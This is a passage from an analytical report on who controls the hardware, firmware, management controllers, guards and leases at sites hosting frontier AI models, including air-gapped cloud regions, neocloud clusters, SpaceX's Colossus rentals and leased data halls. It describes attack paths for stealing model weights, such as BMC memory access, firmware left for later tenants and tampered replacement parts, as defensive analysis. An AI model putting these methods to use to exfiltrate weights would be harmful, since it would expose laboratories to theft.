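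Google Distributed Cloud comes in a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no outside network link. The air-gapped version's management tools work without Google's cloud or the internet, and Google advertises it as able to stay disconnected permanently. According to Google's user guide, an infrastructure operator sets up the hardware, patches it and installs upgrades, while the customer's administrators control accounts, networks and quotas. The operator can be Google or a trusted partner. Google named the Belgian telecoms company Proximus as its first partner.

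The air-gapped racks use industry-standard equipment rather than Google's own designs, so the trusted computing base includes other manufacturers' firmware. Google still offers its own AI models on them, accepting that a copy of the weights will be in a building it does not guard. Another laboratory would have to accept the same risk to run its models there.

### Regions for classified work

Cloud companies also run regions for classified government work. AWS describes its Top Secret cloud as completely isolated, both physically and from other networks, with round-the-clock support from US citizens who hold security clearances. In October 2025, AWS (2025) opened a second region for work at the lower Secret level. AWS says it now also admits cleared companies to its Secret cloud and advertises generative AI to them. The US government accredits these regions, which is firmer evidence than a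 product page, but neither the assessments behind the accreditation nor the identity of the sites' guards is public.

Oracle's counterpart, Oracle Cloud Isolated Region, differs in that the customer may run it. Oracle or a partner can also do so. A customer that runs the region also patches its firmware with packages from Oracle. The packages arrive by hand or through a cross-domain solution, a guarded device that passes checked files between networks with different levels of secrecy. Oracle (2026) says that running the region takes about 50 people at first. It trains them and keeps its own engineers on call for harder problems. Oracle also says that the region can include frontier generative models and can be used to train new ones.

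Updates are infrequent under this arrangement, so a firmware flaw that Oracle has already fixed on its public cloud may stay unpatched for longer behind the air gap. The flaw would be harder to exploit, though. Malicious code could still enter in an update package, but it would have no connection for sending out two terabytes of data, so someone would have to carry the data out.

A laboratory that lets its model into such a region gives up some control. It can't remotely monitor the model's use or withdraw the model, and its employees need clearances to inspect the machines. It also has to trust the government's vetting, which reduces the risk from insiders but doesn't remove it. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied National Security Agency files in 2013.

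### What single tenancy protects against

When a site has only one customer, attackers can't use another customer's account on the same hardware to reach that customer. The GPU flaw LeftoverLocals, for example, is of little use to an attacker who can't rent time on the same machine. A separate console and identity system, such as Oracle's, also helps against flaws like ChaosDB in services that many customers share. Anthropic probably gets less of this second benefit at New Carlisle if its machines are managed through the same control plane as the rest of EC2.

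Dedicated infrastructure can serve more than one organization. AWS lets a "trusted community" share an AI Factory, and an Oracle customer can order a Dedicated Region for several tenants.

A campus dedicated to one laboratory can meet RAND's SL3 requirement for unshared machines. SL3 also requires independent security staff, so a laboratory on a campus that Amazon owns and guards would have to post its own guards to meet that requirement.

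The provider's staff, firmware and update channel all remain when a site is dedicated to one customer. AWS builds its AI Factories from the same infrastructure as its public regions, and Oracle upgrades a Dedicated Region in the same way as its public ones. A faulty or malicious update would therefore reach a dedicated site just as it would a public region. Oracle's staff also use their corporate identities to access customers' regions. An intruder who took over Oracle's identity system, as Storm-0558 took a signing key from Microsoft, would be closer to gaining access to every Dedicated Region, but would still have to get past the hardware security keys and time limits.

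Dedicating a site to one customer can help an attacker choose a target. On a public cloud, an attacker first has to find out which of the provider's many buildings hold a model. But anyone can find satellite pictures of the dedicated New Carlisle campus, along with its tenant's name, on Epoch AI's website.

### If the provider's staff left

Oracle's *Dedicated Region Overview* describes its product as a cloud in a location that the customer controls, and AWS's phrase about operating independence suggests something similar. One way to test such claims is to ask what would happen if the provider's staff left and cut their connections, perhaps because of sanctions, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. Providers don't publish plans for this, so the answers below are inferences from who controls the equipment and console and who employs the trained staff.

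| Arrangement | What the customer could still do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's or Microsoft's campus | Load its model elsewhere, if it keeps a copy and the keys | The whole site |
| Oracle Dedicated Region | Guard the building, cut the power and perhaps let running jobs continue | Repairs, patches and monitoring |
| AWS AI Factory | Guard the building, cut the power and perhaps let running jobs continue | Repairs and patches, and probably the ability to start or change machines from the console |
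| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, with a partner as operator | Carry on with the partner's staff and the local management tools | Google's updates and its support for the partner |
| Oracle Cloud Isolated Region, with the customer as operator | Carry on with its own staff | Oracle's update packages and on-call engineers |

The entries about running jobs are uncertain. In its *Overview of Compute Cloud@Customer*, Oracle promises that applications on that smaller product, which connects to its cloud in a similar way, keep running when the link to the control plane fails. It makes no such promise for Dedicated Region in its architecture guide, which requires the circuits to stay active. The AWS FAQ doesn't cover what happens to jobs in a factory that loses contact with its parent Region. Even if the jobs continued, nobody on site would be trained or authorized to repair the machines.

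Dedicated Region and AI Factories therefore fail the test, because the customer could shut the machines down but could not run them for long. A laboratory on Amazon's or Microsoft's campus could do neither. AWS's classified regions probably fail too, since AWS's own cleared staff support them. The two air-gapped systems come closest to passing when someone other than the provider operates them, and they also give the provider the least access to the weights. The connection that lets a provider repair a machine remotely also gives it a way to reach what the machine stores, so a customer can't easily keep remote repair while blocking that access.

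Even there, the provider still writes the updates. The 50 or so people who replace its staff also become insiders, whom the customer has to vet and watch. Oracle gives that figure for a region that can start at three racks. A laboratory might need several hundred people to run a campus the size of Mount Pleasant on the same terms.

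## Who runs the machines in a cluster reserved at a specialist AI cloud?

A laboratory that wants to run its own software on whole servers, without hiring hundreds of people to keep them working, can reserve a cluster at a specialist AI cloud, or neocloud, such as the American companies CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies typically offer bare metal, meaning servers without the provider's own hypervisor. In 2025, Lambda offered clusters of 512 to 2,000 GPUs for one to three years, and of up to 64,000 GPUs for three to ten years.

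Frontier labs generally rent bare-metal servers and give the neocloud's staff read-only access, according to Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. They work with SemiAnalysis, which tests and ranks neoclouds. Bare metal has no hypervisor, which would be the easiest way for the provider's administrators to read a customer's memory. But the provider usually still repairs the machines and controls the network and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which are used to manage the machines remotely.

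### What the laboratory controls

When Lambda hands over a private cluster, the customer supplies a login key and receives administrator rights on all the GPU servers. The customer can delete accounts, patch the operating system and set the rules for the firewall between the cluster and the internet. A separate management network connects the BMCs, the power strips and the control ports of the switches.

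Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes the three levels of support the company sells. With physical-only support, Lambda's staff replace broken parts on request and have no login unless the customer grants a temporary one. With co-managed support, they keep a login that the customer can revoke, and an audit trail records their actions. With managed Kubernetes, Lambda alone administers the servers, and the customer can't log in to them directly. A laboratory that chooses managed Kubernetes for convenience gives up most of the control it gained by renting bare metal.

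Lambda sets the BMC passwords before delivery, and even with physical-only support it doesn't say who holds them afterwards. It encrypts each cluster's stored data with a unique key but doesn't say whether it keeps a copy of that key. Traffic between storage and the GPU servers is unencrypted by default, because Lambda relies on the locked hall to protect it. A checkpoint would cross the network in readable form unless the laboratory had encrypted it first. On AWS, the Nitro cards encrypt network traffic.

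### Who can reset, reinstall or reflash a server

Nvidia's *NICo* describes open-source software from Nvidia that the company's cloud partners can use to manage bare-metal servers. The manuals detail what an operator does to a server before, during and after a customer's rental.

After a technician racks and cables a server, NICo finds its BMC on the out-of-band network, logs in with the factory password and replaces that password with one the operator controls. According to Nvidia's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup*, the BMC must then accept commands to switch the server on or off, change its boot device, turn off Secure Boot (a check on the signatures of startup software), update firmware and open a console. A console works like a keyboard and screen plugged into the machine, so the operator would still need a password to get past the tenant's login prompt.

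According to Nvidia's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo next brings the startup and BMC firmware to the operator's chosen version, locks the startup settings and cuts the link that programs on the server could use to reach the BMC. It then boots the operating system image that the tenant chose and leaves the installed software alone. Nvidia's *Network Isolation* lists tenants as having access to their own servers, drives and network segments, but not to the BMC or the startup firmware's settings.

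| Action | Tenant | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | Yes, from the operating system | Yes, remotely through the BMC |
| Reinstall the operating system | Chooses the image | Starts the installation and controls the boot order |
| Update startup or BMC firmware | No | Yes, normally only when no tenant has the server |
| Decide which servers can talk to each other | Within its own network | Across the whole site |

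The operator can update firmware only when a server is empty because NICo schedules updates that way, but the BMC would accept the command at any time. Eclypsium, a firmware security firm, argues that a BMC needs continual access to the main processor's files and memory to do its job. If so, whoever controls the BMC might be able to read model weights while the server is loading them.

Most Nvidia-based AI servers contain a second small computer that the operator can control, called a data processing unit, or DPU. It is a network card with its own processors and operating system, and it does roughly the same job as AWS's Nitro cards. On its newer product, Bare Metal Instances, Lambda runs both the BMC and the DPU, and sets the DPU so that software on the server can't reach it. The customer gets direct use of the processors, memory, GPUs and disks. But the DPU emulates the server's boot disk,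 so the customer's operating system loads through a computer that Lambda controls.

CoreWeave runs software called Nimbus on the DPU of every server. Nimbus separates customers' networks, can take over firewalling and encryption from the main processor, and confirms that each server has joined the right customer's cluster. Data encrypted on the DPU is readable there first. CoreWeave's public description of Nimbus doesn't cover which staff can log in to the DPU, whereas AWS has at least made a promise about staff access to its Nitro cards.

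CoreWeave also updates the BMC, startup and GPU firmware before it puts a server into service, even for customers who don't use its managed Kubernetes. Its servers store no data locally and receive their configuration each time they boot. A stolen server would therefore contain no checkpoint once powered off, but restarting a server depends on CoreWeave's systems.

The operator may soon also have some control over the private network between GPU servers, which carries parts of the model's calculations during training. Nvidia describes software that lets the data processing unit (DPU) monitor a server from outside the tenant's control and manage connections on that network.

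A laboratory can check some of this itself. Lambda gives customers access to the server's TPM, a security chip that records measurements of the software the server starts. As on AWS, the laboratory could tie its decryption key to those measurements, which would expose altered startup firmware or a swapped operating system. The measurements mostly cover what the main processor starts, so they may not reveal a change inside the BMC or DPU.

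### Servers that pass from one customer to the next

Reusing rented servers is riskier with bare metal because the previous customer had direct access to the hardware. In 2018 Eclypsium tested IBM's SoftLayer cloud by renting a bare-metal server, making a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, returning the machine and renting it again from another account. IBM's cleaning process had removed an extra administrator account that the testers had created, but it left the altered firmware, the BMC's main password and log entries from the earlier rental in place.

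In February 2019, Eclypsium published a flaw in IBM's cloud servers that it named Cloudborne. A malicious customer could have left spying firmware on a server for the next tenant. SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reported that IBM issued a fix and rated the flaw low severity. Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium had first written to IBM more than five months before publication, and thought other providers had the same weakness.

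Nvidia's current software blocks the path that the testers used, since a tenant's programs can no longer send commands to the BMC. When a tenant leaves, NICo erases the drives, resets the adapters for InfiniBand (the fast network between GPU servers), clears the TPM where the hardware supports it and rechecks the firmware. Two of the remaining protections are optional:

- Attestation is off by default.
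- Rewriting the firmware from a clean copy is a manual procedure. According to Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*, operators do it only if their own policy requires it.

The routine firmware check compares the server's firmware version with the operator's standard version. Eclypsium changed one character in a comment, so its altered copy would probably have reported the right version number and passed such a check. Rewriting the firmware from a clean copy would have removed the change.

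The handling of GPU memory is less clear. Nvidia lists erasing it between tenants as a feature, but the detailed cleanup procedure has no separate result for that step. An operator can also use an emergency command that Nvidia warns skips cleanup entirely and may leave the previous tenant's operating system running. How well a machine is cleaned therefore depends on the operator's settings and staff, which a tenant can't normally inspect.

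Server reuse matters less to a laboratory that reserves a new cluster for several years. It is still exposed when the provider swaps in a spare server from its general stock, when the laboratory rents extra machines for a few weeks, and when the contract ends. Lambda wipes drives to a published US standard at the end of a contract and has a certified contractor destroy failed drives. It makes no similar public promise to rewrite firmware.

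### Tests of 25 providers

Providers' actual configurations can be less secure than their manuals describe. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 neoclouds, working as ordinary customers. At some providers they could reach the BMC network. At one, a misconfigured InfiniBand network let them list 532 machines and connections, including other customers'. Another provider used a single key that gave it administrator rights on every server in the cluster.

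In the worst case, the testers combined several old flaws to run programs on the machines of a second customer account, which they had set up themselves. Across the providers, they could also see information about other customers, including banks, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. They reported the problems to the providers, who fixed them or confirmed that a fix was on its way.

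Some of these failures came from sharing, and a laboratory with its own cluster and its own switches would avoid them. The finding about DPUs also applies to dedicated servers. On at least one server, the provider had left the DPU in its default mode, in which anyone with administrator rights on the server can change the DPU's software. A bare-metal tenant has those rights, and reinstalling the server doesn't undo such changes, so one tenant could leave altered software for the next.

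SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies, and the article leaves most of the providers unnamed. It shows that serious mistakes occur in the industry, but a laboratory can't use it to judge a particular supplier and could ask for an audit instead. Lambda has a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an independent auditor tested its controls over time. It shares supporting documents through a portal, some only under a confidentiality agreement. Such an auditor examines the company's procedures and would not normally reverse-engineer its firmware.

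### Guards, cages and repair staff

Lambda rents space in other companies' data centers. It limits entry to its own employees and data center staff with a specific need, though local authorities may also enter where building codes require it. Lambda's *Security you can verify* says that vetted partners help install the machines. Lambda checks its landlords partly by reading their SOC 2 reports, so a laboratory's assurance about the guards at a site may depend on two audits, Lambda's and the landlord's.

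If the customer requests it before installation, Lambda builds a steel-mesh cage or a walled room around the cluster. The customer can run the badge reader, install cameras and post its own guards. These measures would meet RAND's SL3 conditions on unshared machines and independent guards. Lambda staff must still enter to replace a failed board, but the customer decides when and can watch. The landlord's rights of entry depend on its lease with Lambda.

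### Beacon Point

A neocloud adds another company between the laboratory and the building, and some arrangements involve even more companies. Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner that now develops AI data centers, is building a campus called Beacon Point in Nueces County, Texas. In May 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced a 352-megawatt lease there. It declined to name the tenant, describing it only as having a high credit rating. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), the lease is worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years.

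The same tenant signed for another 352 megawatts in July (Quartz, 2026). According to The Tech Capital, the first power is expected in early 2027 and the second group of halls in the second quarter of 2028.

According to press reports, Nvidia leases the halls from Hut 8, Lambda installs the chips and sells the capacity, and Anthropic uses it. Hut 8 has confirmed only its own part. The Tech Capital guessed from the secrecy that the tenant was a company such as Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. Nvidia would fit Hut 8's description of the tenant, and Hut 8 is following Nvidia's standard design for very large AI sites, but any large buyer of Nvidia chips might want that design. The table assumes that the press reports are correct and that Lambda operates here as it does elsewhere.

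| | Likely holder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Hut 8 | Its own announcements |
| Construction and support for critical systems | Jacobs, an engineering company, and Vertiv, an equipment maker | King & Spalding, Hut 8's law firm |
| Lease of the halls | Nvidia | Press reports; Hut 8 has not confirmed it |
| Guards and entry lists | Unknown | Not public |
| Ownership of the servers | Unknown | Not public |
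| Repairs | Lambda, perhaps with contractors | Inference from its usual practice |
| BMC, DPU and choice of firmware version | Lambda | Inference from its newer bare-metal product |
| Signing of GPU and DPU firmware | Nvidia | Normal practice for Nvidia hardware |
| Operating system and storage keys | Anthropic, if it rents bare metal and keeps its own keys | Inference |

Hut 8's lease is triple-net, meaning the tenant normally pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. Such a tenant often runs the building too, so Nvidia, or a company it hires, might decide who can enter. Anthropic's contract would presumably be with Lambda, which would depend on its own agreement with Nvidia. Anthropic might have no direct contract with the company that employs the guards.

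Nvidia would also be in an unusual position, because it would hold both the lease on the halls and the keys that sign the GPU firmware. Its certificates could still reveal tampering by Lambda, but they would offer little protection against Nvidia.

Lambda's cage and customer-run badge readers might solve part of the problem if the lease allows them. There is still time to negotiate because the site has no power yet and can't hold any weights.

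### When the operator builds rival models

Anthropic also rents machines from SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026 and makes the Grok models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 Musk called Claude's behavior "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Three months later Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Verdict reported that the deal soon expanded to a second site, Colossus II.

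SpaceX may have had technical reasons for renting out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company had trouble using the site for Grok. Signals took too long to travel between it and two other campuses more than 10 miles away, its network equipment was aging, and it mixed several generations of chips.

The two companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, describe the price and exit terms. The newsletter *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them.

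| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 325,000 GPUs across both sites | Full delivery expected in December 2026 |
| Price at full capacity | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month |
| Total | About $44 to $46 billion, by the newsletter's calculation | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End | May 2029 | During 2029 |
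| Earliest notice | After three months | After January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |
| Notice period | 90 days, for either side | 90 days, for either side |

The exit terms changed several times. Under the version of SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) quoted on May 20, either side could leave on 90 days' notice, with no minimum period mentioned. On May 28 Musk described the arrangement on X as a 180-day lease with 90 days' mutual notice, and added, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The final prospectus of June 12 set an initial period of three months, which with the notice comes to about 180 days. Anthropic's October filing covers agreements the companies had amended since May. Its amended filing of November 10 still listed the price as about $3.1 billion a month, according to IBTimes UK.

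The short term lets SpaceX take the machines back. When the SEC's staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed the agreements themselves, SpaceX answered on June 1 that its business did not depend on them, because it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. Under the October terms, either company could end one agreement in April 2027 at the earliest and the other at the end of May. If SpaceX took the machines back, Anthropic would have to replace them but would still have its weights, assuming it keeps copies elsewhere. The SpaceX ceiling is roughly 13% of Anthropic's total commitments, which IBTimes UK puts at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

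Access to the weights is a separate matter, and the published terms don't settle it. SpaceX's filing calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" and describes what Anthropic buys as access to compute capacity. This suggests that SpaceX's staff or contractors guard the halls, repair the servers and run the management network, much as Lambda or CoreWeave would. The published terms do not reveal:

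- who may enter the rooms where Anthropic's models run;
- who holds the BMC passwords and decides when to update firmware;
- whether Anthropic chooses the operating system and holds the encryption keys;
- how SpaceX separates Anthropic's machines from its own;
- who owns the data on the machines, and how SpaceX must erase it afterwards.

The separation matters most at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 when it signed the agreements, according to the filing Willison quoted. The same technicians may work on both companies' machines.

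Microsoft, Amazon and Google all make their own models, so it is not unusual for an operator to compete with its tenants. A rival developer could make better use of stolen weights than a firm that only rents out machines. Its researchers could study how the stolen model works, or train their own model on its answers, without releasing the copy. Anthropic might find this hard to prove, since a copy taken through the BMC would leave no trace in Anthropic's logs.

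SpaceX also has strong reasons not to misuse its access. Its accounts show that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion by the newsletter's calculation. Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic. SpaceX plans to sign similar deals with other companies, and would lose that business as soon as a theft became known. Nothing in the filings suggests that SpaceX has misused its access. But these incentives apply to the company as a whole, and do less to restrain a single employee or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account.

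The operator can also learn a lot without seeing any weights. Whoever runs the site can measure each hall's power use, which may reveal when a large training run begins and ends. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues found a monitoring system that let any customer see how busy other customers' GPUs were, the names of their projects and how many requests their models were answering. That access was a mistake, but an operator collects much of the same information during normal maintenance. Some of it would be of little use to Lambda, but SpaceX could use it to plan its next model.

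## What does the landlord still control in leased data halls?

A laboratory that doesn't want another company to hold its servers' BMC passwords can buy the servers and install them in leased halls. In this arrangement, called wholesale colocation, the landlord provides a finished hall with electricity, cooling and locked doors, and usually charges by the kilowatt. The tenant sets the BMC passwords, chooses among the firmware versions that Nvidia and other vendors have signed, runs the management plane, and has to find the staff to do this work.

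Smaller customers rent a few racks or a cage in a room shared with other companies. HPE's *Service Description* for its colocation service offers two kinds of cage. One runs from the raised floor to the false ceiling, leaving the spaces below and above it open, and the other runs from slab to slab, closing them off. Telx's *Master Datacenter Lease* (2011) covers space in what its title page calls "multi-occupant datacenter rooms" in Dallas. A wholesale tenant has the hall to itself, so no other company's technicians have a reason to be inside.

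Neoclouds have become large tenants of this kind. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that moved into AI data centers, has contracts with CoreWeave for about 590 megawatts at six sites and expects $10.2 billion from them over 12 years. According to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* (2026), Galaxy has handed CoreWeave the first 133 of 526 megawatts at a former bitcoin mine in West Texas, on a 15-year lease.

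These landlords are keen to distance themselves from the machines. When a patent owner sued Core Scientific over equipment in its buildings, Core Scientific replied that the equipment was CoreWeave's and that it only let CoreWeave use the space, according to Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Points to CoreWeave in Patent Suit*. A laboratory that leases a hall directly is in CoreWeave's position. If it rents servers from CoreWeave instead, it relies on both CoreWeave and the landlord.

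### Two leases on file with the SEC

Listed companies must file their most important contracts with the SEC, and some of these are data center leases. In July 2009 Equinix, a colocation provider, leased two suites in an eight-story, multi-tenant Chicago building from Digital Realty, a large data center landlord (Equinix, *Turn Key Datacenter Lease*, 2009). In August 2025 CoreWeave leased six 25-megawatt halls in one building from a subsidiary of Applied Digital (exhibit to Applied Digital, *Form 8-K/A*, 2025).

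| | Equinix in Chicago, 2009 | CoreWeave in Applied Digital's building, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | The landlord staffs a desk at the main entrance day and night | The landlord provides guards on site day and night |
| Hall doors | The landlord's key cards, which the tenant may replace with its own system | The landlord's key cards |
| Cameras in the halls | The landlord's, aimed only at the exits and the emergency power-off button | The landlord's, under rules in a schedule that the filing omits |
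| Landlord's entry | The tenant must hand over copies of all codes and cards | Redacted |
| Room where outside network lines arrive | An unrelated company, telx, runs it | The tenant must order its connections to carriers through the landlord |

In both buildings the landlord provides the guards, so either tenant would have to post its own guards to reach RAND's SL3. A landlord may hire guards through a security firm that has no contract with the tenant.

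In Applied Digital's building, the landlord's key-card system controls both the front door and the halls. Whoever administers that system can presumably create a card that opens a hall. CoreWeave may have a right to approve each card, or a second lock of its own. Those details would be in Schedule N, which sets the terms for access control and is not public.

Equinix could replace the landlord's card readers with its own if it gave ten days' notice and the landlord approved the plans. It then had to give the landlord a copy of every code and card. On these terms, the landlord can still get in, but the tenant has a record of each time the landlord's card opens the door. If Equinix kept the landlord's system, the landlord made the cards for Equinix's customers and charged $35 for each one after the first. If an intruder got in with a card the landlord had issued to Equinix, Equinix bore the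 loss.

Digital Realty promised to install no cameras in the suites except those covering the exits. These cameras record who comes and goes but not screens or keyboards, which gives the tenant some privacy. The landlord holds the footage, however, so a tenant would want its own cameras to investigate a theft by one of the landlord's employees.

Applied Digital redacted the clause headed "Access by Landlord", except for a reference to Schedule N. The two companies also filed a redacted version of Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease* (2025), a contract they had signed for another building three months earlier. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Applied Digital's staff must give notice or accept an escort, or what counts as an emergency. Landlords commonly insist on a right to enter without notice in an emergency, since a fire or a burst pipe in one hall threatens the whole building.

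Tenants negotiate over these points. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises data center tenants to guard against unauthorized access by landlords and their agents in the clauses on maintenance and construction as well as the one on entry. A laboratory might ask for a list of named technicians, an escort from its own staff, a narrow definition of an emergency and a written report after each emergency visit.

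An audit can show whether a landlord follows its own rules. Applied Digital must obtain certain security certifications within six months of the first hall's start date, but their names are withheld from the filing. An auditor's report on Digital Realty covers two of the five categories in the American accountants' standard, security and availability, but not the separate category of confidentiality. That is reasonable for a company that sells space and power, but it leaves the tenant responsible for protecting data.

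### Default, sale and foreclosure

Applied Digital, the landlord, waived any lien on CoreWeave's property, so it can't hold the servers as security for unpaid rent unless it first wins a court judgment. If CoreWeave still doesn't pay after written notice, Applied Digital can end the lease and sue for damages.

Machines that stay behind after a lease ends are less safe. Applied Digital can send a notice about anything still in the halls, and if CoreWeave does not remove it within 30 days, the landlord may dispose of it as it likes. Accelerators lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off, so the danger is an unencrypted drive left behind by a bankrupt tenant that has laid off the people who knew about it.

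A laboratory that rents from CoreWeave would have little say in any of this. Under the lease, Applied Digital has obligations only to CoreWeave, so the laboratory could lose its machines in a dispute between the two companies and have no claim against Applied Digital under that contract. It might have a separate agreement, but none is public.

The landlord can also change. Applied Digital generally may not sell the building to a competitor of CoreWeave without CoreWeave's approval. Competitors are defined as the companies that CoreWeave names as such in its financial reports, plus a limited number that it can add by written notice. A company that competes with one of CoreWeave's customers, such as a rival AI laboratory, is not automatically included. If Applied Digital's lender forecloses, the new owner becomes the landlord. CoreWeave would normally keep its halls, but a company it had not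 chosen would then control the guards and the card system.

### Remote hands

Many colocation companies sell a service called "remote hands", in which the landlord's technicians do small jobs on a tenant's machines when the tenant asks. They press a power button, reseat a cable, replace a failed drive or read out an error message over the phone, so the tenant doesn't have to send its own engineer. Some landlords do more. HPE, for example, works with customers to install new systems as they arrive.

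A technician on such a job has physical access to the server's drives, USB ports and cables, and to the port that connects the BMC to the out-of-band network. The tenant still holds the BMC password and the encryption keys, so the technician can't simply log in, but they can plug in a rigged USB cable or fit a tampered-with replacement part. The access log wouldn't look suspicious, because it would show an authorized person where and when they were expected.

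A large tenant can do without remote hands, the service in which the landlord's technicians work on the tenant's equipment. The published parts of the CoreWeave lease make the tenant responsible for all maintenance of its own equipment. A 25-megawatt hall can hold more than ten thousand GPUs, and at that scale equipment breaks often enough to justify an on-site repair crew. Remote hands are more tempting at a site with only a few racks, perhaps in a foreign city where the laboratory wants to serve users quickly. Even one rack can hold a complete model, so such a site is still a worthwhile target for theft.

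Tenants can make the service safer by keeping spare parts in their own locked store, requiring two people for each job, watching the work by camera, and taking a server out of use before anyone opens it. They can also keep the server out of the cluster until it passes an attestation check. These measures take time, though, and tenants use the service to save time.

### Power, cooling and building controls

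The landlord still has to maintain the equipment around the servers, even if its staff never touch the servers themselves. Applied Digital maintains the power distribution units, backup power, fire suppression and liquid cooling that serve CoreWeave's halls. Liquid cooling brings the landlord's work much closer to the machines than a rooftop chiller does, because the coolant has to reach the racks. Some of this maintenance may take place inside the hall, so a lease that bars the landlord from the hall altogether would be hard to carry out.

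A computerized building-control system reads temperatures and pressures, drives pumps and chillers, and may also handle generators, alarms and door locks. An intruder who took it over couldn't use it to read model weights, which never pass through it. But the intruder could stop the coolant, and the accelerators would overheat and shut down within minutes. A false leak or fire alarm could bring technicians and firefighters into the hall when the tenant's rules on visitors are hardest to enforce. Many buildings also unlock their exit doors when a fire alarm sounds.

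The building-control system may also share a network connection with the tenant, for example to receive rack temperatures for the cooling plant. An intruder could then move from the cooling system toward the servers, much as the attackers did at Target. A tenant can reduce this risk by using its own sensors and allowing readings to flow only one way, to the landlord's system.

The landlord can probably also track each hall's power use and so tell when training runs happen, as a site's operator can. CoreWeave pays for the electricity the building uses, and under the lease each hall's capacity is measured at power units that serve only that hall.

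The simplest control in the building is the emergency power-off button, which cuts the electricity to a room. Anyone inside the room can press it. In Chicago, Digital Realty's cameras covered this button.

### The rooms where network lines meet

Outside network lines enter a data center through a "meet-me room", where technicians connect them to the tenants' cables. CoreWeave's building has two of these rooms. In Chicago, every connection between tenants went through the meet-me room, except a few that used direct conduits. The landlord had handed control of the room to telx, so Equinix needed a contract with telx before its lease could properly begin.

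Someone working in a meet-me room can disconnect a tenant or copy the traffic on a line. If the tenant encrypts its traffic before it leaves the hall, the content is protected, but the volume and timing remain visible. The limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends also belong inside the hall, because the landlord's or telx's staff could remove them if they were in the meet-me room.

### American and Chinese tenants in one building

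Tenants of leased data halls can share a building with other companies. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, published in *Lawfare*, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that there is an almost unnoticed espionage threat when American and Chinese companies lease space in the same building. Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman was an AI engineer for several federal agencies.

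Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant bound by Chinese intelligence law. Short-term local contractors routinely replace servers, and a tenant or technician with regular access could hide a listening device nearby or swap a component for an altered one without any sophisticated hacking. They consider this easier abroad, away from American oversight, and point to Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions on data centers while American companies look for space in the same markets. Vacancies are close to zero, so tenants take whatever space they can get, and landlords rarely disclose who else is on the floor.

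The evidence mostly concerns the opportunity for tenants to steal from one another. Shah and Feldman report that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, but neither figure shows how often American and Chinese companies are neighbors. They open with the Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 for fear of surveillance of a nearby nuclear missile base, a concern unrelated to sharing a building. They describe no case in which one tenant stole from another, but victims might not notice such a theft or might keep quiet about it, so the lack of cases is only weak reassurance.

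A locked private hall already keeps neighbors from being one rack away. A neighbor would have to get through the hall door, much like any other burglar. A tenant that owns its servers also avoids another danger on Shah and Feldman's list, flaws in virtualization software and GPUs, because it shares no machine with its neighbors.

Other dangers remain because tenants still share the landlord's systems. A neighboring tenant has a legitimate reason to be in the lobby, the corridors and the loading area, where new servers arrive. It may be able to recruit a guard or cooling engineer who can enter both halls, and it could attack the building controls from inside. A device on the other side of the wall might pick up radio emissions, which are more likely to reveal an encryption key than a whole model.

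Shah and Feldman's argument is therefore strongest for small installations in shared rooms, especially where the tenant also relies on remote hands. It is much weaker for the 150 megawatts that CoreWeave leases from Applied Digital. CoreWeave pays for all the electricity that building uses, which suggests that no other tenant uses it for now, although the lease lets the landlord bring other tenants onto the property.

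One proposal is for regulators to set standards for entry, staff screening and hardware vetting in data centers that house sensitive AI projects. A U.S. rule of January 2025 would have made companies keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, which a wholesale tenant with its own machines does anyway, but Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a draft measure against Chinese equipment in American data centers.

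At sites abroad, where American regulators have no jurisdiction, they want companies at least to know who their neighbors are. Asking the landlord may not be enough. Equinix could let its customers install machines in its Chicago suites without the landlord's consent, but it had to give the landlord a list of those customers. CoreWeave can do the same in its halls, and the published text of its lease doesn't require a list. A laboratory in a building with several such tenants would need each of them to disclose its customers, and would have to keep asking as those customers changed.

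## What does a tenant gain when the building is made for it?

A tenant that signs before construction can choose the doors, pipes and camera positions instead of accepting the landlord's choices in a finished hall. It may also take over maintenance that would otherwise bring the landlord's staff inside. How much it gains depends on several terms that often appear in the same contract.

A powered shell is a building the landlord delivers with outer walls, a roof and an electricity supply but an empty interior. The tenant installs and maintains the backup power, cooling and inner walls.

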